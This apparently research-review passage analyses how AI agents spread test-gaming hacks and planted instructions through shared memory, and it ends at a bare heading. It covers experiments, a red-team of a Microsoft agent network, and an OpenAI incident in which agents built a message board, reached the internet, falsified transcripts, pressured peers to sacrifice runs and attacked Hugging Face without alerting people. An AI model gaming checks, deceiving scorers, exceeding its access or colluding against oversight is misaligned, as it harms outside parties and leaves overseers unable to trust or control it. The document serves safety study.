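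Selecting agents for high scores does not always make them more likely to game the measure. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes agents that rewrote their own harness, the software that directs the model's work, and kept the versions that scored well. On a separate task, writing code for graphics chips, the original version gamed the measure in 55% of cases, a later one in 39% and a still later one in 32%. The researchers did not find out which rewrites caused the drop. A harness is not a memory of past tasks, so this result doesn't contradict the memory experiments.

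### What an experimenter's text can and cannot show

Before a technique can spread, an agent has to discover it and record it. Experiments that plant text in an agent skip both steps, so they can't measure how often agents would do them unprompted. For example, a planted instruction could pass from one agent to the next in half of their meetings, whether agents would write such an instruction themselves once in a hundred tasks or never. To estimate that rate, researchers have to give agents ordinary work and count how often they write such instructions.

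The adoption rate also depends on the planted text. Researchers often look for the wording that works best, which can make agents seem easier to influence than an ordinary note would. Planted text can also make agents seem harder to influence, as it did in Vaid's experiments. The trained source agents in Hu and colleagues' work wrote their own hacks, so their code was closer to what a fleet of agents might produce.

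Planted text is more useful for studying channels because researchers know what they put in and where. They can check which agents received it, whether it survived a restart, and how it changed on the way.

### Instructions bred to spread

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that lead an agent to pass them on to other agents. To write texts containing such ideas, they had a language model, Kimi K2.5, produce variations on a set of texts, tested how well each one spread, and started the next round from the ones that spread best. They used Kimi because Claude models refused to write the texts.

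In one setting, six agents worked on a shared coding project. One carried the planted text and could only send messages, while the other five could also write files and keep private notes. The texts promoted whale welfare, AI welfare, the supremacy of one country, or AI rule over humans. Papadopoulos and colleagues counted an agent as infected only if its final notes clearly argued for the idea.

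The harmless ideas spread widely. The idea of AI supremacy spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B, but not among those running Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Some infected agents stopped their assigned work and changed files to preserve the message. When the source could reach only one teammate, and that teammate had to persuade the rest, few agents adopted the idea.

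The other setting tested whether a text could be passed on through many such steps. Two agents met, exchanged messages for ten turns each, and then lost the conversation, keeping only their files. An infected agent later started again, read its files and met a new agent. Besides ideas, the researchers tested requests, which ranged from saving a cryptocurrency advertisement to deleting a user's files. With the best texts, the infection rate fell slightly at the second meeting and then stayed roughly constant.

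### Where the agent saves the text

Each agent in these chains had a soul file, which the researchers named after a feature of OpenClaw, a popular program for running agents. The software inserted this file into the agent's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before anything else. The agent could rewrite its soul file, and it could also save text in ordinary files that it had to open. The table shows what happened, as percentages of attempts, when agents carrying one of the action texts met a new agent.

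| Where the carrier had the text | New agent infected | Carrier failed to pass it on | New agent did not take it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent, planted in its soul file | 61 | 1 | 38 |
| Later agent, in its soul file | 55 | 23 | 22 |
| Later agent, in another file | 17 | 68 | 14 |

Agents that saved the text in an ordinary file usually failed to spread it because they overlooked or dismissed the instruction to do so. Excluding those failures, new agents took up the text in about 71% of attempts by agents that had saved it in their soul file and 55% of attempts by the others, a much smaller gap than when all attempts are counted. The agents chose where to save the text, so those that used an ordinary file may also have been less convinced by it.

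This suggests that, with shared memory, it matters whether the software puts entries into every prompt or the agent has to look them up. Hu and colleagues put them into every prompt in their shared-memory test, which leaves agents more exposed to them.

The texts also changed as agents retold them. One message first claimed that agents owed their existence to American technology. It ended up as a note about the Linux system they ran on, and it kept spreading after losing its political content. Breeding the texts produced a remedy, a request that each agent copy the text word for word. A shared store doesn't need this request because it gives every reader the same words.

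### How easily the spread stopped

A short warning about ideas that try to spread themselves made agents almost completely immune to them. The warning still worked when the researchers tried to breed new texts to overcome it. In many cases, the warned agent persuaded the infected one to remove the text from its soul file.

Other protections were less deliberate. Agents with work to do often focused on their project files and didn't pass the text on. Telling agents that they were on a social network made them more suspicious of messages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune to the action texts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted them strongly. GPT-5.4 had rejected AI supremacy in the coding project but was about as susceptible to the action texts as Claude Haiku 4.5, so resistance to one kind of text doesn't guarantee resistance to another.

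The researchers also built an imitation of Moltbook, a social network for agents. Their breeding method produced no successful text there, partly because unrelated posts diluted the message. A text spread moderately well among Gemini 3 Flash agents when an installation program overwrote their soul files, but this relied partly on ordinary malicious software. In records from the real Moltbook, the researchers found several attempts at self-spreading messages but no evidence that any had been very successful.

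The warning might not work as well against a cheat in shared memory, because the bred texts were conspicuous. They contained requests for agents to rewrite their own instructions, and many contained references to consciousness, resonance and surviving a loss of memory. A note that returning an empty answer passes a test has none of these features. Late warnings had little effect in Vaid's experiments, where the content was ordinary code.

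### Memory that new agents inherit

Agents can also receive memory when another agent creates them. Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026), in *When Child Inherits*, examined systems in which a main agent creates subagents for parts of a task. A subagent can inherit all of its parent's memory, a selected part, or none. Cai and colleagues express the rule for a parent a and a subagent b as follows, where m stands for an agent's accessible memory and σ(a, b) for the part that the parent selects:

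- full inheritance: m(b) ⊆ m(a)
- partial inheritance: m(b) ⊆ σ(a, b)
- no inheritance: m(b) = ∅

They found that OpenClaw did not enforce such limits and built working attacks to demonstrate it. The attacks also worked with models from five other companies, so the fault lay in the software that managed the agents. They also found that the memories of a parent and its subagent can diverge after the subagent starts, leaving the subagent with outdated information. If an operator then deletes a bad note from the parent's memory, the subagent may still have it.

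Their proposed defences give each subagent only the memory its role requires and track later revisions. These would limit what gets passed on, but they wouldn't stop every bad note. Under full inheritance, a subagent is allowed to receive everything its parent knows, including a cheat that looks like a useful lesson. Under partial inheritance, a note on passing tests might well count as something a programming subagent needs. The attacks show that content can pass from parent to subagent, but they do not measure how often subagents act on it.

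### A live network

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks on an internal platform with more than 100 agents, each acting for a person. The agents ran on several OpenAI models and had weeks of conversation history. They became active every few minutes to post in forums, send messages and trade.

In one test, an attacker sent an agent a single message, framed as a relay game, asking it to hand over private data and pass the instructions on. All six agents in the test group did so, each choosing the next recipient. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than 12 minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. The message could spread without shared memory because each agent forwarded the full instructions.

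Another attack used a public record. The attacker got one agent to post a false claim that another was behaving suspiciously, and prompted a few others to support it. The thread grew to 299 comments from 42 agents, some of which invented more evidence. One agent called it a witch hunt and got more downvotes than upvotes. The votes and comments made the claim look better supported than it was, much as repeated passes can raise a cheat's ranking in a skill store.

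Microsoft's team also had three fake accounts pose as auditors and refer a target agent to one another for confirmation. Many agents complied, and one ran a function that added the attacker's text to its system prompt. In the chain experiments, text spread best from the system prompt. A small fraction of agents took up security habits that limited the attacks. Microsoft Research presents these as case studies without comparison groups, so they show that the routes exist on a working platform but give no general success rates.

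Controlled experiments provide some numbers, but they measure beliefs and biases rather than ways around rules. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026), one agent in a group of ten spread invented claims, and acceptance among the other nine reached 83.4%. With five such agents, it rose only to 89.4%. Acceptance was lower for claims about mathematics and science than for those in most other fields.

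An agent's position in the network also affects how much its bias influences other agents. *Corrupting Ties* (2026) tested a network with one central agent and four around it. Injecting a bias into the central agent produced a divergence of about 27% in the other agents' decisions. Injecting it into up to three of the outer agents barely changed the central agent's final decision, and injecting it into all four produced a divergence of about 13.5%. A shared memory is similarly central because every agent reads from it, but unlike the central agent, it cannot question what it receives.

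### Influence without a readable message

All the planted texts so far contained something a reviewer could recognise. *Thought Virus* (Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a bias can pass between agents without any mention of its subject. The experiment relied on an odd effect in which a language model's preference for a particular number can make it more likely to name a particular animal. In the small model Qwen2.5-7B, the number 613 was linked to lions.

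The researchers told the first of six agents to favour such a number and to spread its preference. Each agent then wrote to the next. Afterwards, the researchers asked every agent for its favourite animal 200 times and compared the answers with those from conversations about random numbers. They discarded the few conversations in which the animal's name appeared.

The bias weakened along the chain but did not always disappear. For nearly all of the ten animals, the third agent still named the target animal more often than in the random-number conversations. By the sixth agent, the difference was significant for only three. The random-number comparison mattered because talking about any number could change the answers considerably.

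Effects were much smaller in a test with three agents and questions about common misconceptions. Accuracy averaged 0.4 to 1.0 percentage points lower with numbers chosen to make the model less truthful than with numbers chosen to make it more truthful. The conversation itself lowered accuracy more, from 78.7% with neutral instructions to about 71% to 74% after the exchanges, depending on the model's place in the chain.

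The association between a number and an animal depends on the model, so this channel should work best in a fleet of identical copies. A scanner for harmful content would miss it because the messages only discuss a number. But the messages in the experiments passed on a slight preference, and a circumvention technique is usually a set of steps. An agent would still have to write those steps in text or code that a reviewer could read.

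## When a technique grows or dies out in a fleet

A technique that one agent copies from another can still die out. In Hu and colleagues' chains, hacks often survived on hard tasks, but honest solutions displaced them on the full set of tasks. To explain the difference, they derived a propagation factor, R. While hacks are rare, each round of copying multiplies their share of the work that passes by about R, so the share grows if R is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1.

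### How the factor works

In this model, only work that passes the evaluator reaches the next agents. Let x be the hacked share of that work. Before each attempt at a new task, an agent sees k past submissions picked at random. If x is small, the agent rarely sees more than one hack, and its chance of seeing exactly one is about kx. An agent that sees one hack produces a hack itself with probability θ₁, so new hacks make up about kxθ₁ of all attempts.

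Most agents see only honest work, and they pass at a rate of u₀. Dividing the new hacks by the passes gives the share that the next round of agents will see:

x(next) ≈ (kθ₁ / u₀) · x = R · x

Suppose a thousand agents each see five past submissions, 2% of the stored work is hacked, and θ₁ is 0.05. Just under 100 agents see a hack, and about five copy it. If the tasks are fairly easy and u₀ is 0.6, about 600 agents pass honestly. The five hacks then make up about 0.8% of the passing work, down from 2%, and R is 0.25/0.6, or about 0.42.

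If the tasks are hard and u₀ is only 0.1, the same five hacks join about 100 honest passes. They now make up nearly 5% of the passing work, and R is 2.5, even though the agents are no more willing to cheat than before. Hacks spread more easily on hard tasks because failed attempts don't enter the store, so there is less honest work to dilute them.

Difficulty may also raise or lower θ₁. A stuck agent may be more likely to copy a hack, as GPT-5.5 was after failed attempts, but a weak model may be unable to reproduce it. Showing agents more examples raises R proportionally, provided that they are as likely to copy a hack shown among ten submissions as one shown among five.

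### Where the formula stops working

The formula leaves out agents that see two or more hacks, so it holds only while hacks are rare. Suppose agents ignore one or two hacked examples out of five but always copy when they see at least three, and when they don't copy, they pass honestly 60% of the time. Then θ₁ is 0, so R is 0, and a 2% hacked share almost vanishes in one round. But if half of the stored work is hacked, half of the agents see at least three hacks and copy them, while another 30% pass honestly, so the hacked share rises to about 63%. When R is below 1, a few hacks will fade, but a store that already holds many may not recover.

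In Vaid's experiments, it took much less to get agents to cheat. One accepted cheat in the shared file accounted for most of the rise in cheating, and rates were only 4 to 10 percentage points higher with three than with one.

The theorem behind R also assumes that agents pick their examples independently, with every stored submission equally likely each time. A working fleet may not meet these assumptions. A search that favours frequently used entries, as HyperSkill's does, would show agents a common hack more often than its share of submissions implies. In a network, it also matters whose work each agent sees. Vaid compared random networks with clustered ones, in which an agent's neighbours are also each other's neighbours. After three rounds of spread, 34% of agents cheated in the random networks and 26% in the clustered ones, though the experiment was too small to establish a difference.

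The response rates must also stay fixed for a given number of hacked examples. They probably changed in the hard-task chains, since the hacks gained more persuasive comments as agents copied them. Finally, some agents must pass honestly, and none may hack without having seen a hack. Vaid's experiments met neither condition. No honest program could pass, so u₀ was zero and R had no finite value. A third of the agents also cheated when the file was still empty. If agents keep inventing hacks, the share can't settle at zero, however small R is.

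In a small fleet, a hack can disappear by luck even when R is above 1. In the hard-task example, each attempt has about a 0.5% chance of producing a hack, so a round of 100 attempts has only about a 39% chance of producing any, while a round of 1,000 has more than a 99% chance. Hu and colleagues proved more generally that, given enough attempts per agent and certain minimum rates of copying, hacks will very probably reach a given share and stay above it for a set number of rounds.

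A hack is less likely to die out by chance when the store is permanent. Each agent in the chains saw only its predecessor's work, so one round without hacks ended the spread. In a store that keeps old entries, an agent can find the hack again weeks later. Old entries also slow any change in the share, because each round adds little to what is already there, but they don't change the threshold, which stays at 1.

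### What a reviewer has to do

A reviewer placed between the agents and the store can push R below 1. Suppose it accepts hacks with probability a_H and other passing work with probability a_N. Hu and colleagues show that the factor becomes:

R(reviewed) = R · a_H / a_N

A reviewer that passes 20% of hacks and 80% of honest solutions cuts R from 2.5 to about 0.63. In the hard-task example, one of the five hacks and 80 of the 100 honest solutions would reach the store, so the hacked share would fall from 2% to about 1.2% instead of rising to nearly 5%.

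A reviewer slows the growth only if it rejects hacks at a higher rate than other work. One that accepts only 20% of everything leaves R at 2.5. To stop the growth, a reviewer has to accept hacks less than 40% as often as other work, since 1/2.5 is 0.4.

In Hu and colleagues' definition, "other passing work" includes programs that simply store the expected answers, so the formula would make a reviewer that lets those through look better than it is. The formula also assumes that a reviewer's standards don't depend on how many hacks the agent that wrote the code had seen. Persuasive comments could raise a_H over time. Showing the reviewer the evaluator's verdict could raise it too, since most of the reviewing models let more hacks through when they knew that the code had passed its tests. If agents see the reviewer's objections and revise their work, θ₁ and u₀ may also change, so an operator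 would have to measure them again with the reviewer in place.

### Estimates of R

Hu and colleagues estimated R for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro with five examples per attempt. They estimated θ₁ by having each model try every problem eight times after seeing one hack and four honest solutions, and u₀ by repeating this with five honest solutions. Neither model produced a confirmed hack after seeing only honest solutions, which supports the assumption that they don't invent this kind of hack unprompted.

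R was estimated separately for each model, on all tasks and on the tasks that model found hard, and for hacks with and without a comment justifying them. The estimate was above 1 in only one of the eight combinations, Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard tasks with hacks that had a justifying comment, where it was 3.40 (95% confidence interval 1.44 to 6.34). In the matching chains, hacks grew for that combination and declined for the other seven.

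The width of the interval matters to an operator. For hacks to die out, a reviewer has to accept them less than 29% as often as other work if R is 3.40, but less than 16% as often if R is 6.34. Hu and colleagues decided to separate the two kinds of hack after seeing the justifications spread, so the match between estimates and chains is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance.

A second experiment tested the formula more directly by changing how much honest work the agents saw. The researchers mixed known honest solutions into the submissions that Gemini 3.1 Pro agents passed along their hard-task chains. If a fraction π of the candidates comes from this supply, the factor becomes:

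R(π) = (1 − π)kθ₁ / ((1 − π)u₀ + π)

Hu and colleagues used their estimates of θ₁ and u₀ to calculate that R would fall to 1 when π was about 0.53. They then ran three chains at each of four levels of π. Hacks grew when no solutions were added, persisted when π was 0.36, and declined at 0.53 and 0.69. At the highest level, all three chains had stopped sharing hacks by the third agent. Three chains per level are too few to locate the threshold precisely, but the hacks responded to dilution much as the formula predicts.

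An operator could use the same method by stocking a shared memory with checked solutions. In the invented hard-task example, a π of only 0.13 would bring R down to 1, because every supplied solution passes while only one in ten of the agents' own attempts does. But the operator needs honest solutions to supply, and these are scarcest on the tasks where hacks spread best.

### Counting cases instead of shares

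Epidemiologists use a similar number, R₀, for the average number of new cases that each case causes when nearly everyone is still susceptible. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) applies it to unsafe behaviour among agents. In its simplest form, R₀ is the number of agents that receive material from an affected agent before it recovers or someone isolates it, multiplied by the chance that each adopts the behaviour. If ten agents read a hack before an operator deletes it, and each has a 5% chance of adopting it, R₀ is 0.5. Each original hack then leads, on average, to one more in total, counting later rounds of copying.

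R₀ counts cases, whereas R compares hacked work with honest work, so the number of hacks in a busy fleet can rise while their share of the store falls. An operator can count cases to track the damage each hack does, and watch the share to judge what the next agent will learn.

### Three forms of amplification

Neither number shows how the fleet would have behaved without a shared memory. Amplification, the extra gaming that a shared memory causes, can take three forms.

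Agents that share a memory may start gaming a check sooner than they would have alone. Suppose each agent has a 1% chance per task of finding a loophole and remembers it afterwards. A lone agent needs 100 tasks on average to find it. Fifty agents with a shared memory make 100 attempts in two tasks each, so the whole fleet could be using the loophole by the third task. Agents with separate memories would eventually find it too.

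Seeing another agent's method may lead some agents to game a check they would never have gamed otherwise. A short trial can't distinguish this from agents gaming the check sooner than they otherwise would have. In the example, about 5% of the separate agents would have found the loophole after five tasks, compared with nearly all of the agents that share a memory. After 500 tasks, more than 99% of the separate agents would have found it too. A comparison has to run long enough to show whether the gap closes.

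**Techniques no lone agent would have found.** Agents can build on each other's partial results. In Hu and colleagues' chains, the later hacks were more persuasive than the one the source supplied. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, found that agents in the OpenAI message-board incident developed a universal cheat for their test within four hours. A technique would belong in this category only if it appeared in fleets that share a memory but not among separate agents that made just as many attempts.

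### Whether copies would find the flaw anyway

Copies of one model might each find the same flaw independently, so identical cheats in a shared memory could be many separate discoveries rather than one that spread. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' results lend this objection some support, since every model they tested gamed specifications on its own.

Copies of an agent can make very similar choices. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 agents that started building a game at the same time. Eighteen of them gave their branch of the code the same name. When Anthropic asked each agent in another group to make something impressive, more than half chose one of two kinds of program.

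Agents that meet in a shared space may also have already been looking for a way to cheat, which is the selection problem from the studies of financial advisers. Anderson argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that agents would have been unlikely to find the message board in the OpenAI incident unless they were already exploring how to cheat. Wu and colleagues add that agents could have ended up on the same board because they had common inputs or found it independently, so their presence there doesn't show that they told each other about it.

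Some agents in Vaid's large networks cheated independently. In the first round after the planted cheat, 11% of agents cheated in the networks where the honest agents kept quiet. Only the planted agent's six neighbours, about 3% of the unscripted agents, could have seen its code by then, so most of those first cheats must have had another cause.

In a follow-up experiment, agents that saw a record of six honest teammates failing the faulty test cheated 14% of the time, although the record contained no cheats. None cheated when the record was empty. Perhaps they learned from the failures that honest work would not pass. A shared memory can therefore increase cheating without passing on any technique, by recording how often honest attempts fail.

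But independent discovery can't explain everything. When Vaid controlled how many accepted cheats agents saw, seeing just one raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86%. At least for that model, most agents that copied the cheat would not have found or used it on their own in the same attempt.

Wu and colleagues found a similar gap for harmful actions, which models rarely started but often continued. They gave four models 20 scenarios in areas such as finance and software release. On normal tasks, the models took the prohibited action in 0% to 5% of cases. When told to continue unfinished work in which a modified Qwen model was about to take that action, they took it in 40% to 95% of cases. That was 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when the researchers requested the same harm directly. Each model ran each scenario only once, so a rate of 5% is a single case, and the actions were not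 specification gaming.

Sharing also adds less when agents have relevant experience of their own. In *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, shared memory raised success on individual web steps by 4.10 percentage points over private memory when agents had no experience of the websites they were tested on. The gain fell to 1.30 points when their own records covered about half of those sites, and disappeared when the records covered nearly all of them. If cheats follow the same pattern as these ordinary skills, sharing should matter most when few agents have met the flawed check. Unreliable records also reduced success more with shared memory. Replacing correct examples with the agents' own attempts lowered it by 5.90 points, compared with 1.53 for private memory.

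### A comparison that would settle it

An operator could test whether agents learn cheats from each other by randomly assigning whole fleets to work with no memory, private memories or a shared memory. Every fleet would need the same model, tasks, evaluator and number of attempts, and an independent audit would have to identify the cheats. Comparing fleets with no memory to those with private memories would show what agents learn from their own past work, and comparing private with shared memory would show what they gain from each other.

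The comparison group with private memory matters because agents can also copy their own earlier cheats. When Vaid labelled an accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents cheated, and all 84 did when the same cheat was labelled as a teammate's. A researcher who compared shared memory only with no memory would have attributed the whole effect to sharing.

A fourth group of fleets could share a memory that keeps failures but leaves out hacked entries. If these fleets gamed the check more than fleets with private memories, techniques passed through the shared memory could not be the reason. The difference in gaming between these fleets and those with the full shared memory would measure how much the hacked entries add.

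Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, used a design of this kind, though not to study gaming. Four agents each received a short arithmetic task and a store that the instructions described as scratch space. Two of them each held half of one calculation, so neither could finish it alone. The agents were not told that others existed. With a shared store, both agents gave the correct joint answer in 49 of 50 runs. A second researcher rebuilt the experiment independently and got 47 of 50. When each agent instead had a private store that looked the same as the shared one, the pair never succeeded in either experiment.

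The experiment also shows that fleets must receive closely matched instructions to be compared fairly. When the researchers removed the request to "check your workspace again before submitting", the number of runs in which GPT-6 Astra agents read another agent's entry fell from 50 of 50 to 1. In Vaid's study, a single sentence about acceptance produced the first cheats. If only the fleet with shared memory received such a sentence, researchers would mistake an effect of the wording for an effect of the memory.

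### Coordinated and independent searches for vulnerabilities

In a related comparison, Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security vulnerabilities in 15 open-source software projects and review each other's findings. A separate agent decided which findings were new and valid. With Claude Mythos Preview as the model, the group found 266 vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens, the units of text that a model processes. Independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million tokens.

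The coordinated group found about 9.9 vulnerabilities per million tokens, and the independent agents found about 3.2. But Anthropic had assigned the independent agents to the core directories of each project, while the coordinated group could look anywhere, and about half of its findings were outside those directories. Counting only the findings inside them lowers the group's rate to roughly 4.9 per million. Anthropic judges the two methods comparable on this basis, so most of the raw difference came from using more tokens and searching more places.

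The two methods had only 12 vulnerabilities in common. This is some evidence that copies don't always find the same flaws, although the two searches covered partly different code. Copies are probably most alike when they start together with the same instructions, and less alike once their assignments and histories differ.

Anderson suspects that coordination helps more in real attacks than it did in this test. Independent agents can find a flaw in one piece of code, but an attack may need several weaknesses in different places, and agents can use each other's discoveries to work out what to look for. Coordination could also help more against an evaluator whose weaknesses can only be exploited in combination.

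The comparison is at best indirect evidence about specification gaming. It measures how efficiently agents find flaws when that is their assigned task, and a separate judge checked their results. An agent that games a test has to decide to look for a flaw while assigned to do something else, and then decide to use it. Anthropic told these agents to look for flaws and never gave them the choice of whether to use one.

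## Incidents in which agents built their own shared notes

In the experiments, researchers chose the shared memory and which agents could read it. In 2026, agents turned systems that people had built for other purposes into shared memories: a store of software packages at OpenAI, a little-used German wiki and a public code repository. These incidents have no comparison groups, so they are a poor basis for estimating how much sharing increases cheating. But they show that agents found a channel, wrote the notes and acted on them without an experimenter planting anything.

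### A request for a missing file

OpenAI trains and tests agents in sandboxes, isolated environments intended to block or limit their internet access. The agents may still need to install software, so OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory, a program that stores software packages, and let many agents use it with the same login. The *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes what followed.

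On 12 May 2026, an agent in training needed a protein database file that it could not reach. It reasoned that an agent in another sandbox might have the file, so it saved a note in the package store that named the file and ended with "upload if found!" The next day, other agents probing the store began to find notes like this one and add their own. The login for installing packages also let them write files, so they didn't have to break into anything.

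The notes soon included techniques as well as requests. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through a flaw in Artifactory, relying partly on what others had posted. A month later, agents were posting explicit instructions for exploiting such flaws. Some agents in a cybersecurity test also gained administrator control of the store. Heavy traffic made the store fail late on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline the next day and replaced it with a clean copy on 6 July, which erased the messages. Some staff had noticed parts of this activity, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand that agents had built a message board.

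### The July board

OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. One of them was ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a specific vulnerability to break into a program and retrieve a hidden string, or flag. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on it, all supposedly isolated from each other. Wijk and colleagues, who investigated the incident for METR and Redwood Research, used the agents' messages and transcripts to reconstruct what they did.

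By the afternoon of 8 July, some agents were already communicating through the rebuilt store. About five hours later, an agent that didn't know about them started what became the main message board. It had concluded that its task was impossible, because the program discarded the output of the bug it was supposed to exploit. It had also noticed that other agents were using the store and that it could create folders there, so it created one whose name was a request for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

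By the end of 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Of the messages that Wijk and colleagues could classify, agents used about 37,000 to share information or ideas, 19,000 to make requests, and 6,700 to report results. About 700 of the agents later attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nearly all the attackers ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

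Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task without breaking into the program. They had also read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag in an unintended way, which discouraged them from relying on this cheat. OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the calculated flag would have passed.

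Agents repeated the belief to each other and called any agent that had seen its calculated flag "poisoned". Some warned newcomers not to look. Hundreds then worked for days on ways to deceive a nonexistent scorer by altering their transcripts, swapping the target program for an easier one, or tampering with the grading. Wijk and colleagues did not establish how many agents eventually submitted the calculated flag. A shared store can evidently spread a false belief along with a true technique. Here, the false belief led agents to attempt much more serious cheating than they needed.

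### Requests, packaged tools, assignments and recruiters

Many techniques spread because one agent asked another for them. It would message the other agent by name, say what it was stuck on and ask for details. Agents with the same task formed teams. About ten hours after the main board began, its founder met a new agent that had the same task and a much larger budget. The founder sent it a file of notes on its own findings and unfinished projects. The new agent read the notes, skipped work the founder had already done, and became the board's most active coordinator for the next two days.

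Agents adopted a technique more widely when someone had packaged it. In one group of projects, agents tried to falsify tool calls, the commands an agent runs, so that the transcript would show something other than what had happened. At least three agents seem to have managed this before the afternoon of 9 July, but few others took up their methods. Then another agent posted a bundle of reusable code, and by the end of the day at least 30 agents had altered their own transcripts. Two days later, an agent posted an improved version in 21 parts, with notes on how to avoid crashing. In all, 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, contained clear signs of falsified tool calls. All of the falsified calls were small tests.

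Wijk and colleagues suggest that the earlier methods failed to spread because nobody had packaged them, though they warn that their reconstructed times may be wrong. One of the three early agents had almost no time to share anything, since its run ended about 22 seconds after it succeeded. The packaging explanation does fit Vaid's results, in which notes without reusable code had little effect on the next agent.

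The coordinator sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and the recipients often passed parts of the work on to others. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, 9 had received work traceable to the coordinator. Because the sample is small, the true share of agents could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%, but even 17% would be a lot of agents for one to influence in a group of more than a thousand.

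Recruiters found agents for experiments that could ruin those agents' own runs. One experiment was meant to reveal how the scorer worked. An agent had to leave behind a script that would report to the board after the agent had submitted its answer and shut down, so the agent itself could not benefit. Several agents tried this on 9 July, and then interest faded. The coordinator later read the old reports, which were still on the board, decided that the idea was important, and appointed agents to find volunteers with little budget left. On 11 July one of the recruits, with technical help from several other agents, sent back the beginning of the command that ran the scorer.

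Some recruiters applied pressure. One told a reluctant agent that it had nothing to lose because it was already poisoned, and that its sacrifice would help hundreds of others. The agent had earlier reasoned, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." It tried to delay the experiment by two hours, then apparently agreed. In the shared-memory tests by Hu and colleagues and by Vaid, agents could only read what others had done. On the OpenAI board they could also argue with each other, a kind of influence those tests did not measure.

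Agents also invented some conventions independently. On 9 July, one agent made a folder to serve as its personal mailbox and announced it, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently without having seen the first. Later, an agent looked at another agent's mailbox seven minutes after it was created and wrote in its reasoning that it would adopt the new convention. Wijk and colleagues could tell the independent inventions from the copies because they had the agents' chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works.

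### How the attack on Hugging Face grew

Agents turned to Hugging Face hoping to find records of earlier test runs or clues about the scorer. On 10 July, one of them found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet, and posted them to the board. Early the next morning, the same agent got private data from a Hugging Face server. A second agent reproduced the method and posted the reproduction.

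Before this breakthrough, about 20% of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack. Afterwards, hundreds left their other projects to join. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began and found that over 90% joined, although some may have taken part only briefly. According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own code on 41 of the servers that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

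To find out why agents joined, Wijk and colleagues had a language model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that started during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
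| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 of the agents joined the attack mainly because of the scorer, and about 30 mainly because of solutions or records. Wijk and colleagues did not check these classifications in detail. If they are roughly right, most agents joined because they expected to learn something useful, and only a minority mentioned their peers. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them and just hoped to find something.

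The agents knew they were not supposed to do this. One noted that attacking outside systems was beyond its task, then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Ethical doubts rarely changed what agents did, though one agent decided to stay out of the attack. Another, asked whether the group should email a researcher for access to a private dataset, vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the agent that had proposed it dropped it. Only three to six agents considered alerting a person, and none did. Some thought reporting was not their task, and some saw no way to do it.

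Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the attack's main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues could not determine why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. The agents had not found a general way to deceive the scorer they imagined.

On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that the earlier agents had left in the package store, and used them to regain administrator access. They did not have to discover the original flaw themselves. A way around a restriction had passed from one model to another, as useful skills did in Chalef and colleagues' tests.

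### Impossible tasks and rewarded exploits

ExploitGym contained tasks that no agent could complete as instructed. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, or 22%, while the benchmark's creators had estimated that roughly 30% to 40% were impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the board. Agents given impossible tasks were in much the same position as the agents in Vaid's experiments, since no honest attempt could pass. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board when they could reason for longer, perhaps because they had more time to exhaust the legitimate options.

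OpenAI trains its models to divide work among several agents and exchange information through an official collaboration tool. That tool was not part of these tests, but OpenAI believes the habit carried over to other channels. In training records, it found agents that had left notes in shared systems, either as reminders to themselves or to test the system. Agents that came across these notes sometimes inferred that others were present and began cooperating through the system.

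Training had also sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environments. In one task, an agent had to rebuild a software library by testing inputs against a hidden original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it, and received a reward. In another task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular timestamp, but the interface couldn't set one. The agent took administrator control of its machine, changed the time, and was also rewarded. OpenAI found that cheating and out-of-bounds probing had increased over training runs that contributed to the research model.

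OpenAI has published no training run that left out one of these influences, so nobody can say how much each contributed. It did find that the tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall by a factor of more than 100 when agents ran with the instructions and software it uses for its commercial products. The agents in this incident ran without those safeguards, so their rates probably don't apply to a commercial fleet.

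### What survived the erased board

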